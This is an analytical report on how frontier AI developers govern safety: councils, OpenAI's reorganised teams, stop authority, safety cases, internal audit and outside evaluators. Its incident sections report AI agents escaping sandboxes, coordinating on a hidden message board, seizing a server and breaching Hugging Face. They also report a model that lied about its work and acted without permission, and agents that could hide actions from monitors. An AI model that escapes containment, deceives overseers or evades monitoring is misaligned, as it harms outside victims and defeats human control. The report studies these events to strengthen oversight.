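Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from very capable AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, led it in 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Chief Operating Officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired, reviews research and products more broadly. Google's Trust & Compliance Council is outside the laboratory.

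One advantage of having a council outside the laboratory is that its members need not depend on the head of research for their budgets or promotions. But under Google DeepMind's framework, a response plan goes to "appropriate" councils, and the framework doesn't specify which ones. Suppose a new model reaches an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the AGI Safety Council wants another month of testing while the Trust & Compliance Council is satisfied that the plan meets the company's obligations. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether one council's objection would be enough to hold the model back. The board is also further removed from the laboratory than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and much else.

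Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, staff from fields such as engineering, product management, law and policy assess a model, sometimes with outside experts. The company's "senior-level decision-makers" then review their work. This resembles the committee of executives in the hospital example, which could change the launch date but included people who wanted the launch.

xAI took another approach in its 2025 risk management framework, which provided for a separate "risk owner" for each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. An engineer who finds that a model is good at breaking into networks would know whom to tell. It is less clear who would weigh that finding against a different owner's, or who would decide if the owner and the head of the product disagreed.

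The table compares the five developers. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on documents and statements from 2026, except for the information on who advises and who decides at OpenAI, which comes from its 2025 framework. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have changed since.

| Developer | Who is accountable | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
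|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | In-house specialists, other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, when a comparison with rivals plays a major role | Risk Reports, internal criticism and the decision, after approval; quarterly updates on reported breaches |
| OpenAI | Head of safety, under the vice president of research and safety | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Safety and Security Committee | The committee oversees safety and security practices; its chair can observe company board meetings |
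| Google DeepMind | No single named officer | Specialists who assess the model and draft a response plan | One or more of three councils | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | No single named officer | Staff from several disciplines, sometimes outside experts | Senior executives | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | A risk owner for each major danger | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

"Unclear" is a judgement about what a company has published. Alphabet's directors may hear a great deal about dangerous capabilities, and Meta may have an executive whom everyone there treats as responsible. But staff, customers and regulators can't hold a company to an arrangement they don't know about, and the company can drop it without outsiders noticing.

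### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

A company can easily change these arrangements, as OpenAI has done. Since 2023 it has set up several central teams to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and has moved much of their work into other parts of the company.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. That October OpenAI added the Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks from its models.

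In May 2024, less than a year after forming the Superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining members into wider research, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever and Leike had just left. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month the board announced its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors that could oversee the company's safety decisions but was poorly placed to do the team's research.

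In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, partly because he wanted to work more independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of a quarrel than Leike's.

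Neither of these teams had the job of deciding whether a particular model was safe to release. The Preparedness team came much closer to a central safety function. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of its framework. It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes his warning that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it".

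In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had held senior safety roles, left OpenAI. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Jain took over temporarily, and OpenAI put the safety department under Glaese, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger was essential to give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI was keeping the Head of Preparedness post.

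The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, in which responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI did not dispute that different leaders were responsible for different risks, and said they all reported to Jain.

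The two accounts are closer than they sound, since both describe specialists handling separate subjects. OpenAI adds that one executive oversees them all, so it may have dispersed its expertise while keeping one person accountable for it. Constantin thinks no single team now looks at all the risks together. For example, the cyber specialists might find that a model can break into laboratory networks, while the biology specialists find that it can interpret stolen research on viruses. Each group might think its own result just about acceptable, and Jain would need staff with enough time and knowledge to see what the two results mean together.

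Chen's reason for the merger is good but incomplete. Safety staff who work beside the researchers can learn about a problem months before launch, when it is easy to fix. But the arrangement also depends heavily on Glaese, who has to want both faster research and enough caution to delay it. In August she sounded willing to accept delay. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to bring training runs up to the new requirements. But she said this after a public disaster, while regulators and reporters were watching. Delay would be harder to accept in an ordinary month when a rival had just released a better model.

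The attack on Hugging Face took place in mid-July, and even the Financial Times put the end of the Preparedness team at the end of that month, so the dates don't support blaming the attack on the team's dispersal. If anything, the attack shows that having a central team didn't prevent a serious failure during testing, but it doesn't show that dispersing the team afterwards was wise.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. In a passage that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, the state attributes the failures to a culture that puts growth and rapid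 development ahead of safety.

No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Still, if the state is even partly right about the warning signs, it would be most useful to know who received them and whether that person could have stopped the test.

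This history is weaker evidence against central units than it may seem. OpenAI has never said that a central team failed because it was central, and researchers who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to think that it neglected their work. The history does show that management could reorganise these teams when it liked. The board committee has been more durable, surviving changes in its membership and in the company's legal form. The agreement with California is one likely reason. A developer that wanted its safety unit to last could give the board a say over whether management may break it up.

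### Scoring what companies publish

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 study covers twelve developers, which allows a wider comparison. Its risk governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. They include whether a company has an executive risk officer and whether a committee advises management on risk.

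For each company and each criterion, Stelling and colleagues gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Readers who disagree with a score can check the text behind it. The researchers then weighted and combined the resulting 780 judgements.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest overall score, at 8%. On governance alone, the median was 20%. The researchers calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. For governance, it would score 75%, and the gap between this and the median was larger than in any other part of the study. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve because companies can borrow from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risks don't exist yet. This is encouraging, because a developer could write down most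 of these arrangements next month without any new science.

Only Anthropic, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft earned any points for having an executive risk officer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were among those that scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

A zero means only that the framework didn't describe the arrangement. OpenAI had senior safety executives in 2025, even though its framework earned no credit for a risk officer. A high score can also mislead. Anthropic earned 75% for a post whose holder had also been its chief science officer, and the score doesn't reflect that he might be approving research he had led.

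The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could gain marks by announcing a risk committee that met only twice a year and approved every proposal. Companies would have a reason to do this if regulators or investors started to rely on such scores.

The December scores also apply to older documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and they recommend change logs so that outsiders can follow such revisions. Anthropic publishes one, so outsiders can see that fewer employees now have a right to the complete Risk Report. They can then debate whether that change was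 justified, which the log doesn't settle.

Other ratings cover more than the written frameworks. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The order is plausible, but a single overall grade can't show whether a company's weak point is the tests, the safeguards or the person who has to act on them.

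## The power to stop a training run or a release

A tester who finds something alarming needs to reach someone with the authority to stop a training run or release. That person needs to know what she may stop, on what evidence and for how long. Several stops in 2026 show how important these details are.

### From a warning to a restart

Some reviews happen at fixed points, such as those OpenAI now requires before a model moves to its next stage. Others follow an unexpected event, such as a test score above a threshold or an alarm from the software that monitors the model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

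Reviewers need to see what the model did for themselves rather than rely on a summary from the people running it. In September OpenAI recommended keeping tamper-proof records of the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Before a release, reviewers have more to read, including test results, a description of the safeguards and objections from any testers who think the safeguards are too weak.

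In an emergency, the same person may have to recommend and decide. An on-call engineer should be able to stop a training run immediately and justify it afterwards, because the company can usually resume from a saved copy if she was wrong. A release can wait for a meeting, so one group can make the recommendation and another the decision.

The decision-maker may reject the recommendation, but the company should then record who rejected it, what they had seen and why, and send the record to the board. Executives would presumably be more careful about overriding their safety staff if they knew that directors would read about it the same week. The record also helps after an accident, when people's memories of whether they had doubts may be unreliable.

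Finally, somebody has to decide what must be true before work resumes. It is best to set this condition when the work stops, before anyone grows impatient. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had tested new monitoring for an internal model that had misbehaved during long tasks. It replayed a small set of situations where the model had gone wrong, and the new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. This is a sensible check for known failures, but a capable model may fail in new ways.

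### Advice, vetoes and automatic stops

The weakest form of stop authority is only advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations that management can reject. Advice can still work if the executive who gets it is open to persuasion or would be embarrassed to explain later why she ignored it.

A veto that the chief executive can override is stronger. The head of product can't launch over the safety officer's objection. Only the chief executive can allow the launch, and she can't say afterwards that nobody told her about the objection. This veto does little, however, when the chief executive is the one who wants to launch quickly.

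If only the board can override the officer's veto, whoever wants the release has to persuade the directors first. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, instead let the company's leaders decide and gave the board a veto over their decision, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Both arrangements give the board the last word, but if the directors do nothing, as busy and half-informed directors often will, the release would go ahead under OpenAI's arrangement and wait under the officer's veto.

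In September 2026 OpenAI proposed letting any one of several reviewers block a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, they would be people such as the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. One cautious reviewer could stop a run, which is a real gain, but how much it helps depends on whether the chief executive can overrule her.

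When a preset threshold triggers a stop automatically, no one needs the courage to order it. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models on a four-level risk scale. The company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below. But people choose the thresholds and do the scoring, so they can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

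Choosing what to measure is also hard. InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet, reports that in December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without getting closer to a perplexity limit.

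Automatic stops are most useful when events move too fast for people to meet first. OpenAI's September proposals included pausing a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. By November, OpenAI's system halted work automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The site also reported that staff could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A veto that only the board can override seems better for releases, where a few days' delay rarely matters.

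### Safety cases and the burden of proof

The power to stop a training run or a release is hard to use if whoever holds it has to prove that a model is dangerous. A safety case instead requires the model's builders to argue, step by step and with evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case for a chatbot that anyone can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, and the evidence comes from capability tests, consultations with experts and attacks by outside testers. The case applies only within a margin that allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model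 and for some further training. The developer must write a new case once that margin is used up.

In the earlier hospital example, a model broke into a replica network on 6 of 20 attempts, and the company's framework required extra safeguards if it could do so "reliably". Requiring a safety case means the builders have to explain why a model with that record is safe to release, instead of the evaluator having to argue that 6 in 20 is reliable. If the builders object that a real hospital would have noticed the attack, they have to support that claim by repeating the test with the hospital's monitoring switched on, and the launch is delayed if they haven't finished by the planned date.

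Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed design rules did not make companies think hard enough about safety. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence for this, and critics worry that they create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write and review. This worry seems serious for AI because the people who build a model know it best and also write its safety case. A reviewer with two days to read 200 pages may still end up having to prove them wrong. Also, no one knows how to show that an AI model has only a one-in-ten-million chance of behaving in a particular way.

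*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But even a rough safety case would be useful if reviewers could reject it and the developer then had to delay the training run.

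### An illustration of why the mandate matters

Whoever holds a veto also has to know whom they are protecting. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model before its safeguards are finished would earn the company $200 million but add some chance of a disaster that costs $50 billion. The company would bear $5 billion of that cost through lawsuits and lost business, and everyone else would bear the other $45 billion.

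A safety function told to protect the company compares the $200 million with the company's expected loss, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion. The two are equal at a 4% chance, so it approves the release at any lower risk. A function told to protect the public multiplies the chance by the full $50 billion, so it has to stop the release at 0.4% or above.

| Added chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Expected loss to everyone | Function protecting the company | Function protecting the public |
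|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10 million | $100 million | Approves | Approves |
| 2% | $100 million | $1 billion | Approves | Stops |
| 5% | $250 million | $2.5 billion | Stops | Stops |

At a 2% risk, an officer with an absolute veto and instructions to protect the company would let the release go ahead, and she would be doing her job properly. The mandate therefore matters as much as the veto. The gap widens if the company can't pay its share. If it could lose only $2 billion before going bankrupt, it would expect to profit from the release at any risk below 10%.

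The calculation is crude. It counts the $200 million as a gain to the public, although customers might otherwise have spent some of that money with a rival, and it leaves out whatever the early release is worth to users beyond the price they pay. A real safety team couldn't tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% risk with any confidence. It might report that the risk was somewhere between the two, and the decision would then depend on which side had the burden of proof.

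### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

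A week later the agents' activity knocked out the server that supplied them with software. On 5 July responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them pass the test.

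OpenAI paused the work before the harm occurred, then restarted it too soon. It had fixed the flaws it found but lacked good evidence that the agents couldn't find others. The technical report gives the date of the restart but doesn't name the person who approved it.

OpenAI took the decisive steps to stop its models only after the harm was done. It began halting the test on 19 July, after a new alarm, and connected its agents to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. On 20 July it also closed the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. To stop a model quickly, a company also has to know everywhere the model is running. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it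 had to shut down another version it had missed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the May sightings and the advice of 27 June, the events most relevant to stop authority.

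OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its new monitoring. This time the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the replay was a fairly easy test. An earlier alarm also wouldn't have helped much if staff had again advised against stopping.

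The 30-minute rule deals with that problem more directly. The alarm on 27 June was real, so nobody could have shown that it was false, and the rule would have called for a pause. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who may pause activity after such an incident and who may approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew this in June.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI acted earlier with Astra, when it had only preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level. On 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Of the stops in 2026, this pause comes closest to what developers promise in their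 frontier safety frameworks, because a suspected capability was enough to trigger it.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones about how the models behaved. These pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face, but before any release of the models concerned. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman publicly explained them as part of a commitment to step in when models' capabilities outpace the company's ability to make them safe. He presumably approved the decision. The announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee, so outsiders can't tell whether either asked for a pause, or for a longer one.

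In September OpenAI repeated that it would slow or stop work "whenever we find" that going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. A developer that makes this kind of promise needs to specify who "we" refers to.

The next stop began on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause came after the model had escaped, but OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it responded far faster than in July. News reports attribute the pause to the company without naming an executive.

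The restart on 1 October was more careful too. OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments, and they succeeded through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a much better basis for resuming than the one in July, though agents could still escape by a difficult route, or the monitors could notice an escape too late.

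OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met this standard. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

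### A cancelled release and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, before any customer had used it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to the interview, which thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the decision resulted from concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. It's unclear whether Jain could have blocked the release alone, or whether she persuaded someone else to block it.

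Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, and it makes the episode a weaker test of the company's safety function than a decision about a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to hold back. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so the head of product and the head of safety had reason to agree. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and hoped to train a better successor from the same base model.

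Anthropic paused some of its training environments in August. Its Claude models had already escaped from testing and breached three companies, so this pause also followed harm. Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer authority to approve decisions to develop models, but that doesn't establish who ordered the pause.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new advanced models. InfoCom reported on 1 December that the company said no safety incident had prompted the decision. If so, it is a rare case of a developer slowing down without waiting for an accident. But a six-week delay won't make a model safer by itself, so a developer that sets a fixed delay should also say what it needs to learn in that time and what it will do if it hasn't learned it.

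### Delay, and models that never reach customers

The obvious objection to a veto is that it causes expensive delays. OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Users wait longer for a model that might help them. Safety staff lose time too, because they can't learn what the model can do while testing is halted.

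A stop can be narrow, which partly answers this objection. In August OpenAI continued smaller runs while holding back the largest, and let each piece of research resume once it met the new requirements. A company that reviews its models early will also have fewer expensive surprises. Some delay will remain, and whether it is justified depends on the size of the danger. In the illustration above, even a function protecting the public would approve a release with a 0.2% risk.

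False alarms are a harder problem, because people who repeatedly have to pause their work for nothing will soon press "continue" without reading the warning. For some long tasks at OpenAI, the monitor pauses the model and the employee using it decides whether to continue. This is practical for minor alarms, but the employee wants the task finished, so someone else should make the decision when the alarm is serious.

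The other objection, that a check placed only at release misses much of the danger, is plainly right. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so a veto over releases would not have applied to it. The risk can also grow once a model leaves the training environment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect internal models to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code.

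The natural remedy is a review at each stage, as OpenAI now requires, although its September guidelines for safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. Senior executives can't and needn't approve every task that an employee gives a model. A developer could set standard limits for everyday use and require the safety function's approval before a team gives a model new permissions, such as using the live internet or changing the company's security settings.

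## Internal audit, outside evaluators and the board

A rule requiring the safety function's approval before staff use a powerful new model does little good if engineers can bypass it or if the function approves every request. Someone outside the function has to check for both problems. Internal auditors can do this from within the company and report to the board. Outside evaluators bring skills and independence from management that internal auditors may lack. Both depend on directors acting on the findings.

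### An internal audit from start to finish

A hypothetical developer forbids internal use of any model above a certain capability threshold until the safety function has reviewed it. The company's figures are also invented, but the audit follows the steps that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes from professional standards.

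The head of internal audit starts with a list of the company's risks, scored by likelihood and harm, and looks for where the most risk remains after existing safeguards. She proposes a plan for the year, which the board approves. In Gomez and colleagues' sample list, theft of a model's weights by a state scores 15 and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. An auditor who copied those scores might not audit the internal-use rule this year. After the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, she would probably move it near the top.

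Her team then requests the written rule, the capability test results, the safety function's review records, the logs showing who used which model, and interviews with engineers. They don't need the weights, which are what a thief would most want. The interviews matter because engineers may describe practices that aren't in any procedure manual, such as everyone using the debugging account when reviews are slow.

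The auditors first check whether the rule would work if everybody obeyed it. They notice that it applies only after the final capability test, although staff can use unfinished versions weeks earlier. Then they check whether people do obey it. They use records from the computing cluster to list every model version that ran in the past six months, because the safety function's own list would leave out any model that nobody had submitted for review. Of 14 versions above the threshold, 11 had approval before anyone used them. Two got it a day late because of slow paperwork. Forty engineers used the last one for nine days before the safety function saw it.

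In a good finding, the auditors would explain that the access system lets any team leader open a model by labelling it a "test" version, and recommend that the system block access until it finds a completed review. A finding that blamed the team leader who let the engineers in would be weaker.

The head of research has to answer in writing. She agrees to the change, names an engineer to make it and promises it by the end of March, but she wants an exception for ten people who fix faults in new models. The auditors can accept this if the safety function approves the ten. The auditors shouldn't design the new access system, because they would later have to audit their own work. If she had rejected the finding, the board would have received her reasons and the auditors'.

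The report to the board also has to make clear how much the auditors were able to see, because a finding of no other breaches means little if they weren't allowed to look for them. Auditors with access to the logs can offer what the profession calls reasonable assurance; otherwise they can offer only limited assurance and have to explain why.

In April the auditors repeat the test on newer models, and one auditor tries to open a model that nobody has reviewed. An email from the engineer saying the work is finished would not be enough to close the finding.

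By then the forty engineers have long been working on another model. An audit like this seldom stops the model that prompted it, but the directors learn from it whether the safety function can actually stop the next one.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives several reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead it. The company may never test for some dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The people who run the tests often built the model, and may play down a worrying score. A sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, challenge staff when they discuss the results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones to judge how reliable the results are.

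They could also check whether the company follows its frontier safety framework in substance as well as form. A pause is expensive, so the people who judge whether safeguards are adequate have a strong reason to conclude that they are.

Schuett's other main argument is that the head of audit tells the board how far it can rely on the chief risk officer's estimate of the risks. Directors who hear only from the chief risk officer have no easy way to discover flaws in her method.

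He cites studies in other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. He found no frontier developer with internal auditors, so nobody could yet study their effect there.

Schuett also names three limits. The first is that auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is not a very good example, since an audit of Google's risk management might well have missed a few wrong answers.

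Senior managers can also capture the auditors, even when the auditors are formally independent, and they rarely need to give an order to do it. For example, an auditor who hopes to join the research department next year has a reason to judge it leniently.

The last limit is that internal audit depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find faults, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests recruiting from both professions and training each in the other's work. Someone trained on company accounts could find the nine days of unreviewed use in the example above, but would struggle to judge the quality of the safety function's reviews of the other models.

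Schuett also cites an expert survey he led, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). He and his colleagues invited 92 experts to judge 50 practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of these, 44 (86%) agreed that the companies should have an internal audit team, and three disagreed.

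Internal audit ranked 36th of the survey's 50 practices by strength of support. The average practice won 85% agreement, and seven, including outside audits of models, won 98%. About half the respondents worked at AI laboratories, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew when choosing experts. They also suspect that the abstract wording made it easier to agree. The survey didn't ask what an internal audit team should be allowed to see or whose launch it might delay, so experts could support the general idea without settling those questions.

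### Who audits, what and how often

Gomez and colleagues sort audits by what the auditors examine. An audit of the model checks, for instance, whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound and whether the filters work. It gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date as people find new ways to trick the model. An audit of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, can use methods from ordinary computer security, and its findings stay current longer.

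Auditing how the company makes decisions is the cheapest kind of audit, but on its own it can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had left known security flaws unfixed. An audit of the internal-use rule would therefore have to cover both who may grant access and whether the software actually blocks people who haven't been granted it.

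The company also has to choose who does the work.

| Who does the audits | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own auditors | They know the company well, and sensitive material stays inside it | Outsiders may doubt their independence; people with both skills are scarce |
| The company's own head of audit, with outside specialists | Inside knowledge combined with technical skill; outsiders lend credibility | More coordination, and confusion over who is responsible for what |
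| An outside firm | Quick to set up; looks independent | Sensitive material has to leave the company; the firm may also want to sell it other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement. This seems the best fit for most frontier developers, because the company's own auditors could read the most sensitive logs while an outside biologist judged the quality of a biological test. A developer could also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

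Auditors hired from the safety team might audit controls they had just helped to design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. The field is so small, however, that the people who have to wait may be the only ones qualified.

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. A frontier developer may train several new models in that time and so need more frequent audits, but each one takes up weeks of engineers' attention. Gomez and colleagues would keep yearly audits for slow-changing matters such as who makes decisions, and add more frequent ones for the fastest-moving risks and a quick review, lasting six to eight weeks, after an unexpected event. Some checks could run all the time. For example, a program could compare the access logs with the approvals every night and flag any model that staff had opened before approval, although somebody would still have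 to check the program.

The hardest trade-off is how much access to give auditors. Auditors who see only policies can judge only what the company intended to do, but letting them inspect the weights and security systems creates one more way for secrets to leak. The proposal would match access to the job. A generalist would read governance documents on ordinary company systems, and a technical specialist would work in an environment with no outside network and no way to copy anything. OpenAI took a similar approach when it gave Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, limited access to two models' private reasoning for a fixed period.

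These recommendations rest on auditing standards and experience in other industries. No frontier developer has yet published a trial of them.

### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator usually starts with the model, whereas an internal auditor starts with the company's controls. The evaluator might discover that a model can break into a hospital network. The auditor would ask what the company's rules required it to do in response, and whether anyone did it.

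Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and may think of tests that the developer didn't, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also work for someone else, so the developer's research director can't deny them a promotion. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to be sure the results meant much outside the settings in which evaluators had tested the model.

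Partly for that reason, evaluators have begun to examine the companies as well. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a report is short because the company is safe or because the report was heavily edited.

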